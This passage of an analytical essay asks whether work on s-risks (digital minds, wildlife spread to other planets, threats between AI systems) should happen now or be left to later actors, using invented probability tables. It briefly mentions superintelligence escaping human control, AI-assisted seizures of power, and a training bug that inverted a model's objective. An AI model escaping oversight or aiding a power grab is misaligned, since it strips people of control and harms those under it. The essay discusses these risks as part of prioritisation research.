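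People disagree about how much to do now. *Which questions can't we punt*, an essay on which AI questions researchers should postpone, suggests leaving many details for later, such as exactly how companies should respond when AI systems report on their own welfare. The essay assumes that huge numbers of digital minds with moral status won't appear very soon. It still supports studying preventive measures that need few resources and asking which early decisions will be hard to reverse.

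A commenter agreed about the details but thought other work on AI welfare was much more urgent, because people could set good norms now with little effort, or at least avoid locking in bad ones. An older article on the Center for Reducing Suffering's website similarly suggests that AI companies could agree beforehand how to proceed if a system showed signs of sentience. Companies should find this easier to accept before any of them has a profitable product that might show such signs.

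### Wildlife on other planets

People might spread wildlife because they love nature, or send microbes to lifeless planets to start evolution there. If nobody protected the resulting animals, predation, hunger and disease could cause as much suffering on each planet as they have on Earth.

A project like this would be hard to miss, but many observers would see nothing wrong with it. The few people whose work might help prevent it have other aims. Space agencies, for example, sterilise some spacecraft, but mainly so that microbes from Earth don't confuse the search for life elsewhere. Researchers on wild animal welfare would have a better reason to object, while some conservationists might be in favour.

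The time available to later actors could be short. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that the minimum energy needed to accelerate 10 billion one-kilogram probes to 99% of the speed of light is less than the Sun puts out in a minute. The probes could reach the ten nearest star systems in around a decade. Anyone who objected and launched a pursuit a year later, at 99.9% of the speed of light, would need about 110 years to catch up.

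Objectors might still be able to intervene after the probes arrive. Animals appeared on Earth billions of years after the first life, so if a probe carried only microbes, people could follow it and intervene long before anything felt pain. They would have far less time if the probe carried the means to grow animals. In either case, they would need access to the planet. MacAskill and Moorhouse think star systems may be easier to defend than to attack, in which case the first settlers could keep everyone else out indefinitely. In practice, objectors might therefore have to act before the probes launch.

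People today can help set the rules for launches. Countries will probably reach major new agreements on outer space by around 2027, and the last significant one has lasted almost 60 years with little change. One option is a temporary agreement that nobody sends settlement probes beyond the Solar System without widespread approval. Countries could sign this without deciding whether wildlife on other planets is good or bad. *Which questions can't we punt* puts space governance among the subjects that can mostly wait, using the example of how to divide up galaxies. That seems compatible with working on a temporary agreement now, because the agreement would give better-informed people time to decide how to divide them.

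If wild animals already live on other planets, their suffering is a natural s-risk, which is a different problem. Baumann worries less about this, because we have seen no sign of alien life and have little reason to expect a new natural source of suffering on that scale. The Center on Long-Term Risk is less reassured, because billions of planets in the Milky Way might be able to support life, and animals could live on some of them without any civilisation that we would notice.

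Nobody can help those animals now, so most of today's neglect is only apparent. Later people might still leave them alone because they don't care, have other priorities, or fear making things worse. Better forecasting should reduce that fear. If people ignore wild animals partly because they can't help them, concern should also grow as helping becomes possible, unless they think nature should be left undisturbed.

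Encouraging people to settle space so that they can help would be risky, because settlers could also cause new s-risks. It seems safer to make people who would settle space anyway more willing to help.

### Finding the weakest condition

The table below gives invented probabilities for the four conditions in each case. Each probability assumes that later actors have met the conditions to its left.

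| Case | Notice | Rank highly | Have power | Act in time | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats between AI systems | 90% | 90% | 50% | 30% | 12% |
| Digital minds | 40% | 40% | 80% | 80% | 10% |
| Spread of wildlife | 90% | 30% | 70% | 60% | 11% |

The totals are almost the same, but the best way to raise each one is different. For threats, raising the chance of acting in time from 30% to 60% would double the total from 12% to 24%, while making sure that everyone noticed would raise it only to 13.5%. For digital minds, a reliable test for suffering could double the chance that people notice. For wildlife, there is more to gain from persuading people that the animals' suffering matters.

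When we count anticipated effort, we should also consider whether it will come in time to prevent the harm. A thousand researchers who start work on AI threats after the systems are in use will add almost nothing to the effort made in time, but a thousand who study digital minds in 2060 might add a lot.

### The case for leaving problems to successors

Later people will know which technologies exist and which minds can suffer, and they may have far more help from AI. *Which questions can't we punt* guesses that AI could make humanity's capacity for strategic research 100 times as large as it is today in about five years, or perhaps somewhere between 1.5 and 15 years. If that added research comes in time, today's research on the same questions could be worth very little by comparison.

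Unknown s-risks strengthen this case. Baumann compares us to medieval scholars trying to foresee the atomic bomb, and he warns that his examples together might be only a small fraction of s-risks. Today's researchers can't design safeguards against risks they haven't imagined, so they can only help prepare their successors to look for such risks and respond to them.

MacAskill and Moorhouse consider an extreme version of the argument: we should work only on keeping superintelligence under human control, because other preparations won't matter if it escapes, and we can ask it to solve our other problems if it doesn't. They accept this reasoning for some subjects. For example, they see limited benefit in searching for new medicines by hand if AI will soon do it much better. They also see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology, which they expect to arrive late.

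Preventing s-risks depends on who controls AI systems, not only on whether the systems are under control. A small group could seize power with the help of AI systems well short of superintelligence. Later systems might be able to work out how to restore a fairer government, but the people who had seized power would control those systems.

MacAskill and Moorhouse give several other reasons to start some work early. Treaties and institutions can take years to set up, even with excellent advice. Early norms may last. Machine learning researchers can influence companies by refusing to work for them, but they will lose most of this influence once AI can do their jobs. They list competitive pressures, value lock-in, digital minds and space governance among the challenges where some opportunities to act could close before superintelligence can help.

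Later actors may also fail to do the work in time. Another commenter on *Which questions can't we punt* imagined a 50% chance that AI would later do over 100 times as much work on a question, and a 50% chance that nobody would do any appreciable extra work. The prospect of later help then reduces the value of working on the question today by only about half. If the chance of later help is 90%, the value falls by a factor of ten. With logarithmic returns, we should put half as much total work into a question with a 50% chance of later help as into an equally important one that nobody else will take up, and a tenth as much if the chance is 90%.

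The commenter thought we could rarely be more than 90% sure that help would come later, because outsiders might not have access to the best AI systems, we might need the answers sooner than expected, or AI might improve at engineering much faster than at philosophy. The last possibility matters especially for s-risks, since so much of the work on them is conceptual.

One co-author replied that a technological singularity could make some kinds of progress so easy that 90% confidence would be reasonable. The co-author also preferred to look separately at the worlds where help doesn't arrive and ask how much we could achieve there. Those worlds probably turn out worse, but it isn't clear whether we have more influence over them. It might be better to make sure that help arrives.

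### A caring world and an indifferent one

We can apply Cotton-Barratt's rule, v = p × n ÷ r, to each of the two kinds of world separately. Suppose a caring world and an indifferent one are equally likely, and the s-risk would be equally bad in both. All the numbers are invented.

| | Caring world | Indifferent world |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of facing the risk (p) | 1% | 10% |
| Usability of present work (n) | 1 | 0.1 |
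| Total effort (r) | 1,990 | 10 |
| Value of another unit (v) | 0.000005 | 0.001 |

Our unit is worth about 200 times as much in the indifferent world as in the other. The risk there is ten times as likely, and our unit is added to 10 others instead of 1,990. Together these factors favour the indifferent world by almost 2,000 to 1, and the lower usability there reduces this to about 200 to 1. Even if the indifferent world had only a 1% chance, it would supply about two-thirds of the total expected value.

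However, r and n may be low for the same reason. If only ten units of effort go into the problem because few people care about suffering, few will want our results either. If usability is 1 in 100, the indifferent world still accounts for 20 times as much value as the caring one. The two are equal at about 1 in 2,000, and below that most of the value comes from the caring world.

For some kinds of work, even 1 in 2,000 may be too high. Advice on making painless minds, for example, prevents suffering only if somebody preserves it and persuades an owner to accept lower profits for the sake of beings the owner doesn't care about. A single figure for the usability of s-risk research is therefore of little help, and we need to ask what would have to happen for each kind of work to prevent any suffering.

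(If the problem has a minimum cost, as in the earlier example with 500 units, an eleventh unit in the indifferent world achieves nothing, however usable it is.)

### Work that doesn't depend on later concern

Some present work would take effect even if later actors were indifferent to suffering. The most promising kind gives them a selfish reason to use it. For example, the Center on Long-Term Risk looks for bargaining methods that AI systems would have their own incentives to adopt. An AI that doesn't care about suffering may still have reason to avoid a damaging conflict, so this research could remain mostly usable.

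Something similar might work for digital minds. If painless workers cost 2% more than suffering ones, an indifferent company will use the suffering ones. If research then cuts the cost of painless workers by 3%, they will be cheaper, and the same company will switch without changing its values. A pause on interstellar launches could also appeal to countries that don't care about wildlife, because none of them would want a rival to claim the nearest stars first.

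Defaults built into AI systems might outlast people's concern too. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that standards for the character of today's AI systems could carry over to superintelligent advisers. But a default that slows growth may not last, for the reasons Buhler gives about competition. A determined owner could also remove a default that doesn't slow growth.

Lasting safeguards can also preserve mistakes. If a training process almost succeeds in teaching an AI to reduce suffering, a small error might make it increase suffering instead. The Center on Long-Term Risk cites a harmless precedent from OpenAI, where a bug trained a language model to produce outputs that people rated poorly instead of avoiding them. An AI completely indifferent to suffering would be less likely to make this particular mistake. Safeguards therefore need testing, and later actors should be able to correct them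 where possible.

### Work that builds later concern

Another way to avoid the problem is to make the indifferent world less likely. In the example, moving one percentage point of probability from the indifferent world to the caring one lowers the overall chance of facing the risk by 0.09 percentage points. People in the caring world would also do far more to deal with the risk if it arose.

If preventing the harm takes between 1 and 10,000 researcher-years, as assumed earlier, and the usability of direct research is 0.1 in the indifferent world, a year of direct research lowers the overall chance of harm by about 0.005 percentage points. On the same assumption about researcher-years, other people's work would prevent the harm about 82% of the time in the caring world and 25% of the time in the indifferent one, so moving one percentage point of probability to the caring world lowers the overall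 chance of harm by about 0.07 percentage points. A year of advocacy would therefore match a year of research if it moved about a fourteenth of a percentage point, which is a lot to expect from one person. But if the usability of direct research is only 1 in 2,000, advocacy needs to move only a hundredth as much probability to match it.

The effect also has to last until the decision. The Center on Long-Term Risk recommends looking for changes that depend on what people do soon and that won't easily reverse. A popular campaign could fail this test if the next generation forgets it. The older article on the Center for Reducing Suffering's site suggests winning basic rights for particular animals, since these could set legal precedents for others. Courts might follow a precedent for decades, but it might not survive a change of government or the settlement of space.

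Greater concern doesn't always reduce suffering. People who come to value digital or animal minds might create many more of them, including some with miserable lives. Efforts to promote suffering-focused values could also provoke people with other values to campaign against them, wasting money on both sides. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore favours encouraging reflection that people with different values would welcome. It also recommends promoting norms against actions that risk immense suffering, which people can accept without agreeing on how much happiness outweighs a given amount of suffering.
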